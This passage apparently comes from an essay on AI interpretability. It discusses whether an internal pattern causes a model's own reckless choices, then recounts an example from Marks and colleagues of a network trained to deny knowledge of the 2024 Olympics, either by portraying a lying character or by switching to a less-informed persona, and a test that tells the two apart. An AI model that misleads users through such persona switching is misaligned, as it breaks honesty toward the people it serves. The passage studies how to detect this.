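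Looking inside the model only partly answers the question. Adding or removing Nadaf's pattern changes the model's behaviour, so the pattern is a cause of that behaviour. But he found it by telling the model who was speaking, and a model might use the same pattern to portray a reckless person and to act recklessly itself. To establish that the pattern drives the model's own choices, researchers would need to show that it is active when the model makes a consequential choice with no character to portray, and that removing it changes the choice.

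Marks and colleagues give an example of deception that such tests would have to catch. In it, a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, but the system still misleads the user. Someone could distinguish the two cases by asking about the Olympics and a 2022 election in the same message, because Alice would know who won the election and Bob would not.
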